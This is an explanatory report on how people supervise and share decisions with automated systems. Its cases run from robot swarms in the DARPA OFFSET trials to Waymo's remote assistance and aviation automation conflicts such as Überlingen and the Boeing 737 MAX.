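One way to assign jobs is by auction. A program announces a job, each robot bids an estimate of what the job would require, such as travel time, and the lowest bidder gets it. Nobody has to know where all the robots are, and if one breaks down, the program can auction its jobs again.

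A simple auction can still give a poor result. Suppose robot A is 1 minute from a parcel in the north and 2 minutes from one in the south, while robot B is 2 minutes from the northern parcel and 10 from the southern one. If the northern parcel is auctioned first, A wins it and B has to collect the other, for a total travel time of 11 minutes. If they swapped jobs, the total would be 4 minutes. Designers can let robots bid for combinations of jobs or trade jobs afterwards, though this takes more communication and computing.

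Robots can also reach agreement by communicating only with their neighbours. Suppose three survey boats in a row are travelling at 3, 6 and 12 kilometres an hour and need a common speed. At each step, every boat adjusts its speed towards each neighbour's by a third of the difference between them. After one step the speeds are 4, 7 and 10, and after two they are 5, 7 and 9. They continue towards 7, the average of the starting speeds, although the boats at the two ends never communicate directly.

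Football-playing robots use a simpler rule to exchange roles. Each robot broadcasts how soon it could reach the ball. The quickest becomes the attacker, and the others defend or move into position for a pass. As with handovers between a person and a machine, a designer can prevent rapid switching, here by requiring another robot to be clearly quicker than the attacker before the two exchange roles.

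In all three methods, people have already made important choices. If delivery robots bid only on travel time, customers at the edge of town may regularly wait longest. Whoever wrote the bidding rule, not the operator, made that choice, perhaps without noticing.

### Steering a group

An operator can guide such a group without choosing each step. DARPA's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme tested this with large swarms of small drones and ground robots at US Army urban training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes one team's system.

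The operator, called the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander could set a goal by pointing to a building and asking for a survey of its outside. Software then picked nearby robots with suitable cameras. The commander could also draw the boundary of an area to search, or load a plan that the team had prepared and tested in simulation. In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compares such plans to plays in American football.

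An operator can also influence a few members and let the rest follow. If the operator holds the third survey boat at 12 kilometres an hour, the other two will gradually speed up to 12, because they keep adjusting to their neighbours. This takes very little effort. But a boat with a faulty speed controller would have the same effect, so the operator needs some way to tell a leader from a faulty boat.

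Boundaries leave more decisions to the robots. An operator can forbid the boats to enter a shipping lane and let them divide up everything else, which is close to what Rammert means by framed interactivity. A boundary needs no attention until a robot reaches it or a change in conditions leaves it in the wrong place.

### What the OFFSET trials measured

At the final exercise in November 2021, Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. About 3 per cent of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181, over 12 shifts) were in the overload range. The researchers conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots.

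The busiest normal operation was on 16 November, when visitors were watching and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. The commander deployed 74 different physical robots in the first 35 minutes, and 16 per cent of the estimates from then showed overload. After the visitors left, the share fell below 5 per cent, although the team added 30 simulated robots. The commander deployed 103 different vehicles in all, so the figure of 100 includes simulated ones, which could not block each other as real ones did.

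The longest overload, four minutes and fifteen seconds, came the next day, when the wireless network kept failing and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles. Managing a few robots over a failing network was thus harder than managing many over a working one. This fits the problem of correlated requests, since one fault cut the commander off from the whole group.

These measurements come from only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using an average from a model of somebody supervising a single drone. Watching the robots was probably a large part of the job, and a constant average cannot show when the visual workload became too high. Stress also seems to have raised some of the other estimates. The trials are good evidence that trained experts can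 launch and guide a very large group of robots, but weaker evidence of how close the commanders were to their limits.

The commander also relied on other people to set out the robots, change batteries and watch for danger. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports that a second team demonstrated one user controlling 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. That team divided its people into five roles, including an engineer who monitored the network and the condition of individual robots.

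### Changing numbers and failed plans

A group of robots can change size during a task as robots break down or return from charging. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) had 34 people watch seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload.

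Small changes in the number of drones hardly affected accuracy. But participants tended to report more workload after a small decrease than when the number had stayed the same since the previous clip, as if some of the earlier effort remained. When the number rose by eight or more at once, accuracy fell, and some participants described stress or panic. The differences after small changes were modest, and software could often spot a missing drone instead. Still, the results suggest that an operator's capacity depends partly on what they were doing just before, which a fixed fan-out does not account for.

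Failures also add to the strain. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers planned a swarm's work with the help of a large language model. They showed more pressure when a task sequence failed and they had to repair the plan with the language model than when the sequence ran without them.

### A warehouse fleet

Warehouses contain some of the largest working robot fleets. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. In its best-known system, low robots drive under shelves, lift them and carry them to people at fixed stations. Software assigns the trips and routes. Staff put goods on the shelves, take them off to fill orders, retrieve items that have fallen on the floor and repair the robots. An employee who enters the robots' area wears a vest that the robots can detect, so they slow down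 or go around her.

Hardly anyone here directs a robot, so the ratio of robots to staff would be a poor measure of control. The employee in the vest can make nearby robots slow down, but she doesn't choose which shelf they fetch. The engineers who write the scheduling software have much more influence over that.

The arrangement works partly because Amazon controls the floor and can keep the public out. Delivery robots have to deal with streets and weather. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams argues that delivery drones make business sense at scale, but will require a single person to be responsible for them. The OFFSET trials make that more plausible, though a delivery company would have to rely on employees who had not built the system to manage it every day.

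### Does a longer reach mean less understanding?

Some loss of understanding seems unavoidable as the number of robots grows. If an operator looked at each of 100 robots for five seconds, one round would take more than eight minutes. The OFFSET drones had batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so she would see each drone only once or twice per flight. She has to rely on summaries and on software to tell her which robot needs attention.

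The OFFSET commanders also found it hard to correct individual robots. They could choose a prepared plan with little effort but had almost no way to change it once it was running. When they could not trust the software to pick suitable robots, they had to select them one by one, and one commander felt "red lined". On another occasion, the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," said the commander, who could still send orders to the whole group.

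Better displays can recover some of this understanding. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people who monitored ground and aerial vehicles reported better awareness when they received touch signals, with or without images, than when they received only images, and their workload did not rise. But participants rated their own awareness, and people can feel well informed without noticing what matters.

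Some evidence also suggests that people handle more than one request well. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), an experiment on guiding automated vehicles past roadworks, found that operators were more satisfied with two parallel requests than with one. The operators were alert and rested, so this doesn't show how they would manage at the end of a long shift.

The power to correct robots is worth keeping even when they seldom need it. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that used robots to search underground spaces under one human supervisor. The team first planned for very little human involvement, but at its first field event the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong objects or locations, so the team changed its design to make intervention easier. The supervisor's workload grew with the fleet, but improvements to the interface later reduced it and gave a better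 view of the robots. One person can therefore supervise more robots and understand them better, up to a point. Beyond that point, a company that adds robots without adding people relies on robots that can stop somewhere safe and wait.

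## Who decides when a driverless taxi asks for help?

Driverless taxis already stop and wait for help from a person who may be supporting dozens of other cars. Waymo describes that person's role as "advice, not control".

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies that run automated vehicles in the United States. The driverless truck company Aurora replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), and Waymo replied in a ten-page letter from Ryan McNamara, its head of operations.

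### One request, step by step

McNamara's letter and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a shorter public account from the same day, describe how a request works. The car's software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed alone. Waymo's assistants do not watch cars for signs of trouble. Each request goes to an available assistant who has passed a test for that type of question.

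Companies differ in what they let their assistants see. Zoox, which also runs driverless taxis, shows its assistants what the car detects and what the software intends to do next. Motional's assistants can use the outside cameras and sensors but cannot see or hear anything in the cabin. Waymo's assistants can presumably see inside for some requests, because their tasks include checking whether a car is occupied or clean.

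Some of the taxi's questions need only a yes or no, while others need a path around an obstacle. At Motional, the software sends the assistant a proposed plan, which she can approve or replace. For example, she might suggest two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area.

According to McNamara, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The software stays in control of the car while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the assistant replies. Little of the wait comes from sending the signal, which has a median one-way time of 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

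The software then checks the advice against what its sensors detect. In a Waymo video from 2024, a car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, then rejoins the road at the assistant's suggestion. Waymo says it tests the software's ability to reject unsafe paths before every release. If the connection fails, the car should find a place to pull over by itself.

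The assistant then returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car. A more experienced team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child reported minor injuries.

### Forty-three cars for each assistant

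Waymo told Markey that its number of cars per assistant was confidential, but it published both of the figures needed to work it out. In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars:

3,000 ÷ 70 = about 43 cars per assistant

If every car were in service, each could occupy an assistant for at most

60 minutes ÷ 43 = about 1.4 minutes an hour

and the assistants would never have a moment's rest. If an answer took 20 seconds, that would allow about four requests per car per hour.

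Some cars in the fleet are off the road, though, because they are charging, being cleaned, under repair or waiting for demand to pick up. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted about 200 Waymo cars at one depot at 2:30 p.m.

Mileage gives a better estimate of how many cars each assistant covers. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If they averaged 15 miles an hour, including stops, about 1,600 were driving at any moment. Divided among 70 assistants, that is 23 cars each, so an assistant could spend 2.6 minutes an hour on each car. At busy times of day the assistant probably has less time per car, because more cars are out and some assistants are dealing with crashes or dirty seats.

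This ratio is not a fan-out, because no assistant is assigned particular cars. The assistants' workload also can't be calculated from it unless Waymo reveals how often the cars send requests. McNamara writes only that requests per mile have fallen.

Each car's need for help will have to fall much further, or Waymo will need many more assistants. DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the fleet had grown to 4,000 cars by October 2026 and that the company planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. With 70 assistants on duty, each of those 20,000 cars could get an average of less than 13 seconds of help an hour. Keeping February's ratio of assistants to cars would take about 470 assistants.

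### What seven companies told the senator

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares the replies and some further correspondence.

| Company | Remote driving | One-way delay in milliseconds | Location of assistants | Assistants with a US driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | No | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | All |
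| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140, at worst 500 | Michigan | All |
| Motional | No | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Nevada | All but a few with a disability |
| Nuro | No | 200 | United States | All |
| Tesla | As a last resort | Not given | Texas, California | All |
| Waymo | No | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | About half |
| Zoox | No | At worst 333 | United States | All |

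Tesla is the only one of the seven that permits remote driving. In its letter, Tesla describes this as a last resort for when everything else has failed and the car is in a bad position. An operator can take over only if the software grants access and the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive no faster than 10 miles an hour (16 kilometres an hour). Tesla's operators can also nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards, lock its doors, restart its systems or change its destination.

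Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the outside lane of a fast road, a specially trained assistant can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Working conditions differ too. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo's can log out when tired, and the system gives their requests to someone else. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention probably matters less here than it does for a safety driver, because assistants respond to requests instead of watching a screen where little happens. But someone who answers similar questions all day may start to answer them without looking carefully.

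None of the companies disclosed how often assistants intervene. Waymo and May Mobility also declined to describe any crashes in which remote assistance had played a part, or to share their internal rules. Motional said it had had no such crashes or near misses. It added that unusual stationary obstacles had accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now accounted for about 6 per cent. That suggests the software has become better at getting around such obstacles, but we can't tell from these percentages whether the total number of requests has fallen.

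### Delay, licences and secrecy

Markey's office argues that long delays are dangerous because an assistant may be responding to an out-of-date picture. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe, but concedes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The companies reply that delay matters much less when the software is driving and can refuse outdated advice.

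The companies have the better argument here, at least about signal delay. Waymo's overseas connection adds a tenth of a second, in which a pedestrian walks about 14 centimetres. If the assistant takes five seconds to answer, the pedestrian walks seven metres. The larger risk is therefore the time a person needs to look and decide, for which Waymo gave only a vague average. Markey's office calls Waymo's two figures for signal delay averages, but they are medians, so half of the signals take at least that long. Waymo did not give a worst case.

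The second complaint is that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence. Markey's office considers a US licence the most basic proof that someone knows American road rules. Waymo says it trains these assistants in local road rules, tests them for each type of request, recertifies them every six months and leaves the most complex work to its American team.

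A US licence would be a sensible minimum, but it is weak evidence that someone can interpret a strange scene through a car's cameras. Error rates for each centre would be much more useful. Waymo already measures how often its assistants are correct and how quickly they respond, so it could probably publish error rates by centre.

The criticism of secrecy is stronger. McNamara fairly objects that the number of requests alone reveals little about the software, because so many resolve themselves before anyone answers. But Markey had also asked what share of sessions led a person to change the car's plan, which would exclude those requests. The companies say competitors could learn too much from such numbers. May Mobility adds that the numbers could be misleading because companies count sessions differently. Regulators could solve that problem by defining what to count.

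In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance against the industry's own best practice, including a visit of several days to one centre. Waymo says the audit confirmed that its staff follow the practice. Such an audit is better evidence about training and procedures than about how often the staff's advice is right.

### The school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes a case in which one piece of advice was certainly wrong. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

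The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, four other vehicles drove past the bus. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

Markey's office takes this as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The NTSB had already said the assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's overseas staff did not make this mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

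The case does show a limit on the software's ability to refuse an assistant's suggestion. It can refuse a path that would hit a cyclist because the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. But this car asked for help because its software could not tell whether the bus's signals were active, so it had much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer. With no child in the car's path, the software may also have judged it safe to drive on.

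#### The recall and the later inquiry

A software defect had caused some earlier school-bus violations. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo's resulting recall of 3,067 vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 had changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. Some cars stopped for a school bus, but the software wrongly classified them as being in its way, and they drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions. It finished installing a correction on 17 November.

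Remote advice did not contribute to that defect. In the January case, eight weeks after the correction, the car stopped as it should have, but a person gave it the wrong answer.

The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and wanted a simpler remedy. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether the company had done so or planned to.

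In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the software fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query may show how many of the later incidents involved an assistant's answer, since investigators have confirmed only one so far.

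### The San Francisco blackout

The Austin case involved a wrong answer, whereas many answers came too late during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, its cars detected dark traffic lights from about noon and handled them well for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, and assistants took longer to respond. Some cars stood at junctions until they received a response. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

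Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other 60 or so cases. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

If Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty that day, as it did two months later, each had only about 12 of these cars to help, although the assistants also served other cities. A ratio well below 43 to 1 was therefore not enough when hundreds of cars needed help with the same question.

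In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, calls the episode an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The timeline partly supports him, since Waymo kept accepting passengers for almost an hour after the requests began to pile up. But the software also contributed to the queue, because engineers had written the rule that made a car wait for a person at a junction it could have crossed. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance.

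### Is it advice or control?

Waymo describes the driving task accurately. The software steers and brakes throughout and resolves most requests before anyone answers, and no assistant can drive the car remotely. Under SAE International's definitions, this is remote assistance, not remote driving.

The description is less accurate about who decides. In Austin, a one-word answer from Michigan determined whether the car stayed or went. In San Francisco, cars stayed where they were because they had no answer. Waymo told the commission that its cars "wait until their requests are addressed", which is hard to reconcile with McNamara's description of software that keeps deciding for itself. At those junctions, the arrangement was closer to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine acts only if a person approves. Fong's robot, by contrast, decided for itself if nobody answered in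 time.

An assistant thus may make some decisions without performing the driving task, and the software can reject movements it detects as unsafe. Calling this "advice" understates the assistant's role, because a car that cannot proceed without an answer depends on the person who gives it.

Law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car's behavior while it waits for help could affect its automation level. Smith considers the car Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it just pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 may be the better label. That label fits awkwardly, because Level 3 requires a person who is ready to take over the driving, and Waymo's assistants can't do that. Smith's underlying point still holds, since a car that blocks a junction until somebody answers has not brought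 itself to safety.

The engineers who decide when a car should send a request have more influence than any single assistant. After the blackout, Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was small, and was now revising them. Waymo can now mark a whole district as having no power, which moves the decision from assistants who approve one junction at a time to whoever marks the map. This should shorten the queue considerably, but a mistake on the map could affect every car in the district.

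### The work left to others

When neither the software nor the assistant can move a car, someone has to go to it, and in San Francisco that was often a firefighter or police officer. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the blackout. The agency, which runs the city's streets and buses, identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

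A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters had to move another Waymo car so that more crews could get into the electrical substation where the power cut had started. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The company knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, but the city recorded at least four and believes there were more, because its staff were too busy with urgent work to report them all.

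Moving a driverless taxi can take firefighters several attempts. They may first try to direct it with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside microphone. If the company's representative can't move the car remotely, the company may release control to a firefighter, who drives it away. The driving has then passed from the software to someone who never agreed to do it and was in the middle of another job.

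Passengers can create similar work. An assistant can speak to a passenger who has fallen asleep, but she can't touch him to find out whether he is ill. If he doesn't respond, someone, quite possibly an ambulance crew, has to open the door.

Smith writes that emergency workers in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising automated vehicles. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, reports that Waymo apologised for the disruption at a city hearing and agreed that companies rely too much on emergency workers to remove stopped cars.

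Tesla says it allows remote driving because of the same problem, since an operator who can drive a stranded car at 10 miles an hour may save a fire crew the trip. But remote driving makes a poor connection more dangerous and would give a hacker more to control. Aurora's trucks have no remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither its staff nor a hacker can drive one remotely, but someone has to go and fetch a truck that gets stuck.

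## Who has the last word in aircraft and ships?

Software in a driverless taxi can reject a path that a remote assistant suggests, and the car can usually stop until the problem is resolved. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so aviation regulators have had to settle in advance whether the crew or the machine prevails when they conflict. Some of their rules date from accidents in which this was unclear. Shipping regulators have begun to do the same for ships with few or no people on board.

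### The controller and the collision alarm

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, often by assigning them different altitudes. In case that fails, airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of the controller.

TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft about once a second. Their transponders reply with their altitude, and TCAS calculates the distance from the time the reply takes. It uses a series of replies to estimate when two aircraft will be closest. It alerts the crew to the traffic 20 to 48 seconds before that moment, depending on altitude. If the aircraft are still converging 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach, it instructs the crew to climb or descend.

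The two crews need opposite instructions. The first computer to choose a direction transmits its choice, and the other takes the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same time, the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its choice. Rammert would call this exchange intra-activity, because it takes place only between machines. But pilots move the controls, so the instructions work only if both crews follow them.

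On the night of 1 July 2002, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a Russian Tupolev was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, under a controller in Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

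| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts the crew to traffic | TCAS alerts the crew to traffic |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent | No order from the controller |
| 36 | TCAS instruction to climb, but the crew descends | TCAS instruction to descend, which the crew follows |
| 29 | Controller repeats his order | Descending |
| 22 | Descending | TCAS instruction to descend faster |
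| 13 | Descending | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS instruction to climb faster | Descending |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. In the BFU transcript, the co-pilot remarks that "it says 'climb'", and the pilot in the right-hand front seat replies, "He is guiding us down." The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The aircraft collided because the two crews followed different plans. Either plan would probably have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. The controller had not told the Boeing to leave its altitude, so under his plan it would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev passed about 1,100 feet (340 metres) below, slightly more than the normal separation. Under the TCAS plan, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended.

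In *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, Johnson (2004) rebuilt the timeline from the viewpoints of both crews and the controller. This is a good way to study the accident because each of them lacked information that someone else had. The controller's screen did not show TCAS instructions, so he repeated an order that was making things worse, and TCAS had no data about his order. He was also working alone and handling another airliner that was coming in to land. Investigators found that his company had for years tolerated one controller working at night while the other rested, according to the findings reproduced by Aviation Safety Network.

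#### How the rule changed

The Tupolev's crew had some reason to obey the controller, because their operations manual treated air traffic control as the more important safeguard and TCAS as an additional one. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had not made clear which should take priority. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that ICAO's ambiguous wording had led national regulators and equipment manufacturers to different interpretations.

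Two Japan Airlines aircraft had already nearly collided in very similar circumstances in January 2001, when one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

ICAO clarified its procedures in November 2003. Pilots now have to follow a TCAS instruction at once, even if it contradicts the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They tell the controller, who then does not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. A later version of the TCAS software is better at detecting that one aircraft is not following its instruction, and can then reverse the instructions to both. The European Union required this version on all airliners from December 2015.

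Giving TCAS priority makes sense because it compares positions every second and coordinates both aircraft, whereas a controller sees a radar picture that is several seconds old and has to speak to each crew in turn. Crews still sometimes break the rule. In an incident that Swiss investigators reported on in 2013, a crew followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's instructions. The two aircraft passed within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles (1.1 kilometres) horizontally. Airbus has since offered an autopilot that flies the TCAS manoeuvre, which the pilot can still disconnect.

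### Limits on what a pilot can do

TCAS leaves the controls to the crew, while flight envelope protection limits what the crew's commands can do. The "envelope" is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft flies safely. One of the main limits is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

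In an Airbus A320, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. If she pulls it all the way back, the computers raise the nose only as far as the wing can bear. They also stop her from banking more steeply than 67 degrees. Boeing's 777 instead makes the controls heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it.

The argument for a hard limit is that a frightened pilot can pull with full force and get the most lift available without judging where the stall begins. The argument against it is that engineers can't foresee every emergency. The NTSB's 2010 report on the A320 landing in the Hudson River, which all 155 people aboard survived, supports both arguments to some extent. The limit allowed the captain to pull the stick fully back without risk of a stall, but the software also weakened his nose-up commands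 in the last seconds, when he was trying to soften the impact.

The computers need accurate sensor data to enforce a limit correctly. On Airbus aircraft, they compare readings from several sensors and turn off some of the protection if the readings disagree too much. The pilot then has to fly more carefully just when the instruments are least reliable. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot and the stall protection switched off, and a co-pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people on board.

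The stall warning could also mislead pilots, according to the French investigators' 2012 report. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. It started again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct thing to do, so a crew could easily have thought that lowering the nose was a mistake.

Comparing sensors doesn't always catch a fault either. In 2008 one of three data units on a Qantas A330 sent repeated bursts of wrong values. A flaw in the flight computers let some of these through, and the aircraft twice pitched down by itself, injuring more than 100 people. The case shows that a system built to prevent dangerous manoeuvres can cause one, but Australian investigators found this combination of faults extremely rare, so it is a poor argument against envelope protection in general.

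### The Boeing 737 MAX

That happened with far worse results on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger and sat further forward than on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the controls would still feel right to a pilot at those angles. MCAS turned the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

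Unlike the Airbus limits, MCAS took its angle of attack from one sensor, although the aircraft had two. It also moved the tail itself, by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds, rather than only refusing a command. The pilot could stop it with the electric switches on the control column, but five seconds after she released them it could start again, and each time it could add another full movement. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted automatic nose-down movement of the tail. Boeing removed that override for MCAS because pilots would normally be pulling back when it was supposed to work.

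On 29 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly countered it, then handed control to the co-pilot, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

Another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. After several nose-down movements, the captain switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, and they reached Jakarta safely. This suggests that the fault was survivable, though it doesn't show that an ordinary crew would survive it. Indonesia's investigators reported in 2019 that this crew had not recorded all of the symptoms in the aircraft's log, so the next crew had little warning.

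#### What the crews knew

Neither Lion Air crew knew that MCAS existed. The FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise any unwanted movement of the tail and respond within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew. But a US House committee found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds in a simulator. An alert that should have shown when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft.

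Even a pilot who knew the procedure had to recognise when to use it. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree, and the nose moved down in repeated bursts. The four-second assumption was probably unrealistic for a pilot dealing with all of this at once.

After the crash, the FAA reminded crews of the procedure and Boeing told airlines about MCAS. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 still crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Its crew knew about the override and switched off the tail's motor. But the aircraft was flying very fast, with the engines still at take-off power, and the pilots could not turn the tail back by hand. They restored the electricity, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

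#### What the redesign changed

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too far, and it can't move the tail further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. The alert for disagreeing sensors works on every 737 MAX. Pilots also have to practise in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had originally tried to avoid because of the cost to airlines.

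The new design gives the pilot the last word. MCAS will sometimes be unavailable, which is reasonable because the aircraft is controllable without it. In December 2022 the US Congress required an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data, although Boeing has until three years after the MAX 10 is approved to fit it to aircraft already in service.

### One pilot during the cruise

Both MAX crews had two pilots who could divide the work, and the flight that survived had three. Some manufacturers and airlines would like to have only one pilot flying for part of a long flight. Under "extended minimum crew operations", two pilots would take off and land together, but during the cruise one would rest while the other flew alone. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, says the longer rest would let a crew fly for longer than the present limits allow. It sees such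 operations as a step towards flights with a single pilot throughout.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* carries a notice that the opinions are those of the outside organisation. African Pilot quotes its June 2025 conclusion that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", even for the cruise. According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), today's cockpits could not sufficiently reduce risks including sudden illness, fatigue, drowsiness and the lack of a colleague to check one's work.

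Supporters of flying with one pilot have not shown that it is as safe as flying with two, and the burden of proof is theirs. This doesn't prove that it would be more dangerous. Because pilots' unions want to protect jobs and airlines want to save on wages, an outside study is better evidence than either side's predictions.

The Air France accident illustrates how little time a resting pilot may have. The captain was on his break when the autopilot switched off, with two co-pilots at the controls. He returned about a minute and a half later, but the aircraft had already stalled, and he had less than three minutes to work out what was happening before it hit the sea. A lone pilot would have had nobody to question her first reaction, though in this case the second co-pilot did not correct the flying pilot's reaction in time.

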